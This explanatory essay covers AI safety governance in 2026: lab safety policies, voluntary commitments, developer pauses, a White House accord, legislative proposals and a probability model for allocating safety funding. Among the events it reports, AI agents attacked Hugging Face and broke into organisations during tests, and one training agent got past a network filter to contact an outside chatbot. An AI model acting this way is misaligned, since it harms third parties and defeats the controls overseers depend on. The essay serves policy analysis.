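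Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the highest safeguards. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic also worried that stopping would let less careful developers take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

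Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and needs outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. But Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not have kept. They also argue that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

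The new policy also changes Anthropic's default. Under the old one, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As in the stag hunt between states, two companies that would both accept stronger safeguards may each wait for the other, and a law could get both to act together.

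A company can also change its policy much faster than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes the policy a poor basis for anyone else's long-term plans.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect their weights and report on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in documents the companies had made public by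 the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple got 13%. The companies did far better on some items than on others:

| Item or commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Mark AI-made images and audio | 92% on average, though half the companies did not make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
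| Share safety information privately with the government | 2 of 16 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Protect the weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 companies (Anthropic) |

The paper also gives the average for protecting weights as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.

Much of this pattern fits companies' incentives. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, but few customers choose a chatbot for its defences against dishonest employees. However, the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, and they had not promised to publish them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Companies may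 have been doing many of these things already, so the scores can't show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. They would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, including Anthropic, so by that count at least eight signatories had no such framework.

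Some companies that did publish did so late or incompletely. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians complained that this broke Google's promise, though Google said it had kept its commitments. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, moving away from the strictest part of what it had signed in Seoul. No signatory faced a penalty, because the commitments did not provide for any.

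### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed down in the second half of 2026, and some of the delays were expensive. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

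Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had stopped external tests of hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India attributed it to the September incident. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for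 October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, postponing the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve the model's security and behaviour. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that it had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

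| Step | Announced or reported | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | 31 August | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | An agent's escape past a filter, and earlier probing of government sites |
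| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra's public release | 28 September | Bad results in internal tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | 30 November | No particular incident, by its own account |

Developers kept competing despite the pauses. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused further general releases until it could better detect misuse. It also reports four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which was Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge.

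### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers of oversight:

- Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems.
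- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should do the checking. It also calls for companies to monitor models during training. But it specifies no common auditor or testing method, and leaves companies to agree on standards among themselves. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would prove a company had kept them, and make that evidence public. The accord sends auditors' reports to a company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

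### Amodei asks for a slower pace, and then for a law

Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown two weeks before the accord, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

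He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

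Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Even willing companies could not simply agree to slow down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, were advising developers on how to reduce this legal risk.

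Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. He wants the law to require:

- risk assessments before a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as before release;
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with power for officials to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access close to an employee's;
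- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one;
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, with power to stop training or use if a company falls short.

Federal rules would be a floor in many areas. A company that followed them could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

This proposal goes well beyond the accord and most of the bills in Congress because it would let officials act during training and covers internal use. Critics attacked it from both sides. One start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objected that it would give officials a "kill switch" without explaining who would control them, and would let large companies write rules that shut out small ones. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, said "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO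 Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full stop neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Anthropic is also voluntarily trying out the waiting period, but for only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. During that time, the new model may still help with safety and security research. The gap between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how much longer the company will wait if its competitors have to wait too.

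### Principle, incidents or the threat of law

Amodei argues that good practices spread through a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure probably works for measures that a company can afford and recruits care about. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators fits the theory, though the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI a separate, strong reason to make it.

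Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. In the two years before July 2026, developers published safety frameworks and signed promises, but none of the leading ones announced a comparable pause in training. The pauses began within weeks of the attacks and mostly dealt with the kind of failure that had just happened. Principle may have affected how companies responded, since the law did not specify how long a pause should last. But a company whose agents have attacked someone else's computers also has to worry about lawsuits, so self-interest would also have favored a pause.

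The effect of the threat of new law is harder to isolate. The US was not close to passing a safety law in August, and Trump openly opposed one, so that threat is unlikely to have caused the first pauses. However, European regulators had just gained their powers, and the US government had shown in June that it could shut down a model without a safety law. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials acted after Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw Fable 5. Developers therefore had reason to think that the government might make the decision for them if they did nothing.

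Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, observed that Democrats were preparing to take over Congress by the time of the second essay. A company that expects regulation has an interest in helping to design it. But Amodei had asked for government action in September, before the election, and his proposals would give officials real power over his company.

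Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence that a developer will act on principle, because the company says that no incident caused it. The delay came soon after Anthropic went public, when investors might have reacted badly, but the shares rose by 5% on the day of the announcement. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up half its lead by waiting that long.

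Anthropic has said it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. Nobody outside the company can hold it to that, and by January its competitors will have had six more weeks to catch up.

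## How the reliability of institutions changes a strategy

A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and a law can fail at any step between being adopted and being obeyed. People deciding where to put money or effort into AI safety therefore have to choose among unreliable options. A simple model makes the choice clearer, though its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the prospects of any real law.

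### A chain of four probabilities

Take the rule that developers must have outsiders test their models, and group the six steps of implementation into four. A legislature adopts the rule, the rule is well specified, a regulator enforces it, and developers obey it in a way that lowers the risk. Then

expected benefit = P(adopted) × P(well specified) × P(enforced) × P(obeyed) × R

where R is the risk the rule would remove if everything worked. Every probability after the first is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. P(enforced), for example, is the chance that a regulator enforces a well-written rule that is already law.

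If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, their product is 0.105, so the rule is worth about a tenth of what it would be worth if it were certain to work. If more staff raised the chance of enforcement from 0.5 to 0.8, the product would be 0.168, and the rule would be worth 60% more without any change to the law.

For a person choosing a job or a donor choosing a grant, the overall chance of success matters less than how much their contribution would raise the probability of one step. A hundredth lobbyist may make no difference to a bill, while one good engineer could matter a lot to an agency that has none. Each percentage point added to one step raises the overall chance by the product of the other three probabilities, which is 0.21 of a point for adoption or enforcement, 0.175 for specification and 0.15 for obedience. A point is worth most at the weakest steps, but those may also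 be the hardest to improve. A grant that raised obedience by three points would add 0.45 of a point overall, slightly more than the 0.42 added by a grant that raised enforcement by two.

### When the steps succeed or fail together

The calculation goes badly wrong if someone treats the steps as independent. Political will, meaning how much cost and delay a government or company will accept for the sake of safety, affects all of them. A government that cares enough to pass a strong law will probably also pay for inspectors.

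Suppose there is a 40% chance that political will is high, in which case every step succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, every step succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance that all four succeed is

0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.27

The average chance of success at each of the four steps is 0.54. Raising 0.54 to the fourth power gives about 0.085, less than a third of the correct overall probability of about 0.27. Each success is evidence that political will is high, which makes the next success more likely, so the conditional probabilities rise from 0.54 at the first step to 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87.

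Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the same method gave him 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the remaining two should go up.

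People also hesitate to use high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the markets' figure implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many careful forecasters would have thought those numbers overconfident, but someone who never assigns probabilities that high can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into more stages.

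Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct, and pessimists about AI policy are not wrong just because they list many steps. Some steps can also work against each other. New York's RAISE Act, for example, became easier to adopt once it was weaker. Where bills pass mainly because they are weak, multiplying the steps' average probabilities overestimates the chance of success. The model with two levels of political will fits a government responding to a crisis better than it fits a government that wants to look active without doing much.

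### Where preparation pays

In the example, about 98% of the rule's chance of success comes from the case in which political will is high. If better wording raised the chance of good specification by five percentage points, the overall chance of success would rise by 1.46 points through that case and 0.08 points through the other. Most of the benefit of drafting bills, training inspectors and designing audits therefore depends on having a government that wants to use them.

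This remains true if high political will is unlikely. If the chance of high political will were only 5%, that scenario would still account for about 81% of the rule's chance of success. But the rule's overall chance of success would be 4%, and policy work might no longer be the best use of the money. Technical work that developers would adopt at low cost, like Anthropic's cheaper jailbreak filters, is useful even where political will is low, because it doesn't depend on a legislature or a regulator.

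A government with strong political will could pay for its own drafts and experts, but it might not have time. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of a plan for slowing AI development, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) for having a plausible plan ready before a crisis. He estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres under an agreement with China is one to two years from ready, and has recommended grants to organisations building it. If governments decided to act tomorrow, extra money might shorten that wait but could not eliminate it.

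*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of an example treaty and a detailed commentary. The paper acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Few governments would sign it today, so its value depends mostly on how likely they are to change their minds.

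Campaigners can also try to raise political will. In the example, increasing the chance of high political will from 40% to 45% would add 3.2 points to the rule's overall chance, twice as much as adding five points to a single step in both cases. But it is hard to know how much a campaign changes the chance of high political will, since most protests seem to have little effect on opinion.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

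In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, sorted responses to the risk of misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into Plans A, B, C and D. Plan A needs the most political will and Plan D the least. In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the scenario that Alexander contributed to, with Greenblatt as one of its six authors. In it, candidates in the 2028 presidential election compete over four plans, also labelled A to D, and a fifth, Plan S.

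| Plan | What happens | Institutions it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| S: shut it all down | A global moratorium on advanced AI development | A lasting agreement among all the states that could build advanced AI, with checks on each |
| A: coordinated slowdown | The United States and China slow down together and verify that the other is doing so | Both governments, inspectors, and controls on the supply of chips |
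| B: fight China | A coalition led by the United States tries to sabotage rival projects to gain time | American security agencies and allied governments |
| C: burn the lead | The leading developers use their head start for safety work, under strong regulation | A capable American regulator, and developers willing to slow down |
| D: race | Developers build superintelligence as fast as they can, under light rules | Very few; safety depends mainly on the developers' own staff |

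Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and the plan delays it until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them into data centres that both countries could audit. Alexander reports that the group behind the plan estimates 98.5% of existing chips could be located. The group calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

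The scenario does not assume that institutions work well from the start. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* notes that in the scenario's 2027, Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. The big changes come after 2028, when the public has become much more worried. This resembles the case with two levels of political will, in which early failures are weak evidence of what would happen after a real change of mood.

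Critics doubt that the mood will ever change enough. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem rather than a fault in the plan. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, because a partial or badly executed version would still help. In the model's terms, he denies that everything has to succeed. For example, if inspectors could verify what happens in data centres but the two countries agreed on little else, each country would at least know whether the other was racing.

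The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, R is much smaller than the plan's proponents believe, and better institutions would not make the plan worth carrying out.

The paper rejects Plan S on the grounds that such a ban would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares, of MIRI, disagrees. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. In a discussion of the plan, a co-author called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

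*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests comparing plans by how many conditions must hold for each to work. It favours work that covers several possible futures, such as a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four. Barnett and Scher prefer a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments first build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. According to the essay, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in more than one way. Counting conditions can mislead, though, because a single condition such as "the United States and China agree" may be harder to meet than five small ones.

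*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* questions whether people should want a plan, because a plan suggests that they will fail by default and must achieve several unusual things to succeed. The essay argues that there is a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. On that view, people can look for measures that each reduce the risk a little, without needing all of them to work.

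### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI had spent most of its existence on technical research into aligning AI, but in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priority. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier development. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, stated the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

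A member of MIRI's communications team, answering a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before. MIRI had also set up a technical governance team, which works on questions such as how to verify an agreement. Its status as a charity limited its work in Washington. At the end of 2024, it had enough money for about two more years (MIRI, 2024).

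MIRI could make this choice even though its own Nate Soares doubts that a warning shot would make governments act, because it only had to think that governments were a better bet than technical research. If technical work cannot succeed in time, futures with low political will are nearly lost whatever anyone does, so effort should go into making high political will more likely and preparing for it. Someone who considers governments equally reliable but thinks that current methods can make AI reasonably safe should reach a different conclusion.

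MIRI's change also had a drawback that the model leaves out. A reader of MIRI's announcement asked whether employees hired for their technical ability could adapt to work that needs quite different skills. A researcher who is excellent at mathematics but poor at persuading legislators may do more good in technical work, even if policy work is more valuable on average.

### Doing without new regulation

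Other strategists expect regulation to fail, or expect companies to capture it, and conclude that as little as possible should depend on it. Some favour technical work, and others favour private governance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a system like the regulatory markets described earlier, but voluntary for developers. Those that joined and met the standards would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

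Offering companies legal protection under private governance would make the law easier to pass, because companies would have a reason to support it. A legislature would still have to grant that protection, and officials would have to be able to recognise a lax private body. The public would also give up some of its right to sue before anyone knows whether the private standards work. Private governance therefore helps somewhat when the legislature is weak, but does little to make up for a weak regulator.

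People who want governments to enforce existing law first argue that courts and agencies already have useful powers. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Laws against fraud, hacking and negligence apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else. Their advantage in the model is that P(adopted) is already 1. Suppose existing law fits frontier risks only half as well as a new rule would, which reduces P(well specified) from 0.6 to 0.3. The overall chance is

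1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.105

the same as for the new rule, with no wait for Congress. But R is probably smaller, since most existing law punishes harm after it has happened. A court can make a company pay for a hospital's broken computers, but nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

Leicht would set up safety institutes before binding rules. He argues that creating an institute provokes less opposition than imposing duties on companies, and that officials who have built up credibility will have more influence at the next political opportunity. He also warns that early predictions of specific disasters can make legislators less willing to believe later, better-supported ones. His approach keeps options open, but it assumes there will be another opportunity. He accepts that campaigners who thought they had only one chance should have pushed even harder.

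### Where the people and money are

The most recent detailed count of people working on AI safety, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, was published in September 2025. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical share therefore fell from three-quarters to a little over half, though part of the change may come from a fuller count.

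The totals are probably too low, since a reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought that dozens of organisations doing some work on AI safety were missing from it. They are also small compared with the industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Funding is growing faster than the number of people was. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Its figures total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

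| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| The other seven | About $32 million | About $138 million |

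Many of these figures are best guesses. Some grants appear twice because funders give money to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. The table also omits what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for how this money is split between technical and policy work. Coefficient reports that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", but fieldbuilding trains people for policy jobs as well as technical ones. Technical projects can use large grants. Redwood Research, for example, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

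Policy work is harder to fund through a charity because American law restricts how much charities may lobby and bars them from supporting candidates. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and its managers said this was partly because of difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. Some political money goes through channels that the bulletin doesn't count. Public First says it spent more on the 2026 midterms than any funder in the table gave in 2025, except Coefficient.

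With so much new money arriving, a donor should consider what the large funders will leave undone. If they can easily pay for another technical project but can't legally pay for lobbying, a small donor who can may do more good by funding lobbying, even if technical work is more valuable on average.

### One funder, two beliefs about enforcement

Suppose a funder has $10 million and three possible projects, but is unsure whether the chance of enforcement is 0.8 or 0.2. We set R at 100 units of risk and keep the other probabilities from the first example.

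The first project is a better draft of the testing rule, which would raise the chance that the rule is well specified from 0.6 to 0.75. If e is the chance of enforcement, its value is

100 × 0.5 × 0.15 × e × 0.7 = 5.25e

That is 4.2 units if e is 0.8 and 1.05 if e is 0.2. Another project would make a safeguard cheap enough to raise the chance that developers adopt it voluntarily by 20 percentage points. The safeguard would remove 10 units of risk if adopted, so this project is worth 2 units whatever the regulator does.

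The funder could also train inspectors. Each ten percentage points added to the chance of enforcement is worth 2.1 units, but training can add that much only if a shortage of skilled staff is holding the regulator back. If ministers won't let the regulator confront a large company, training might add one percentage point, worth 0.21 units.

| Project | If enforcement is likely (0.8) | If enforcement is unlikely (0.2) |
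|---|---|---|
| Better draft | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| Cheaper safeguard | 2 | 2 |
| Training inspectors | 1.05, if it adds five points | 2.1 if staff are the problem; 0.21 if politics is |

A funder should pay for the draft if it expects strong enforcement. If it expects weak enforcement, it should first find out why. Training specialists is slightly better than the safeguard if the regulator mainly lacks people, but the safeguard is far better if the regulator lacks political support. The EU's AI Office may have both problems, so training specialists for it is worth less than its small staff would suggest.

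If the funder thinks the two beliefs equally likely, the draft is worth 2.6 units on average, still more than the safeguard. The draft remains the better choice as long as e is above about 0.38, which requires the funder to give the optimistic belief at least a 30% chance. A funder can therefore think that regulators will probably fail and still have good reason to fund policy work.

Learning which belief is right would also be valuable. Leaving aside the option of training inspectors, a funder that knew in advance could choose the draft in one case and the safeguard in the other. It would get 3.1 units on average, about 18% more than by always choosing the draft. So it may be worth holding back some of the money until there is better evidence, unless the delay would make the projects less useful.

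### Events that should change the allocation

An event is informative if it is much more likely under one belief than under the other. Return to the 40% chance of high political will, and suppose that some event has a 60% chance of happening if political will is high and a 10% chance if it is low. If the event happens, the chance of high political will rises to

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

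The chance that all four steps succeed rises from 27% to 53% if the event happens, and falls to about 16% if it doesn't. Another disclosure law would change these numbers much less, because governments pass weak laws whether or not they care much about safety.

| Event to watch | What should get more money if it happens |
|---|---|
| By August 2027, the AI Office makes a frontier developer change a safeguard or hold back a model | Drafting, and technical experts for regulators |
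| By August 2027, the AI Office has sent letters but opened no formal safety case | Technical work, and campaigns for political backing |
| Congress overrides state frontier laws and puts little in their place | Cheap safeguards, lawsuits under existing law, and work outside the United States |
| In 2028 an Illinois auditor reports a serious failure and the developer keeps it on | Better audit methods and more auditors |
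| In 2028 a developer replaces its auditor after a critical report | Campaigns for central payment and random assignment |
| The EU postpones its high-risk duties again | Alternatives to formal standards, such as codes of practice |
| The United States and China test a way of verifying each other's data centres | Verification technology and treaty drafting |
| Independent laboratories agree on a test for loss of control | Rules that require developers to pass it |

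Some of these events have more than one explanation. If the AI Office opened no case by August 2027, it might have been timid, or developers might have fixed their problems after receiving its letters. Evidence that a company changed its safeguards in response would support the second explanation. A developer might replace an auditor because the auditor was incompetent, so one dismissal should count for less than repeated dismissals.

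Early in 2027, Anthropic's decision on whether to extend its pretraining delay and its competitors' response will give some evidence about voluntary restraint. If Anthropic extends the delay because its safety work is not good enough, and a close competitor also waits, developers may be willing to adopt more than just the least burdensome safeguards. If Anthropic extends the delay alone and loses customers, others will be less likely to copy it. Technical researchers would then have more reason to focus on making safeguards less burdensome.

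Funders can decide in advance how they will respond to an event. The funder with $10 million, for instance, could commit to moving from the draft to the safeguard if its estimate of e fell below 0.38. It could also write down how much a year without a formal case would lower that estimate. Without a written rule, a funder that has already paid for several years of policy work may find it too easy to explain away each disappointment.
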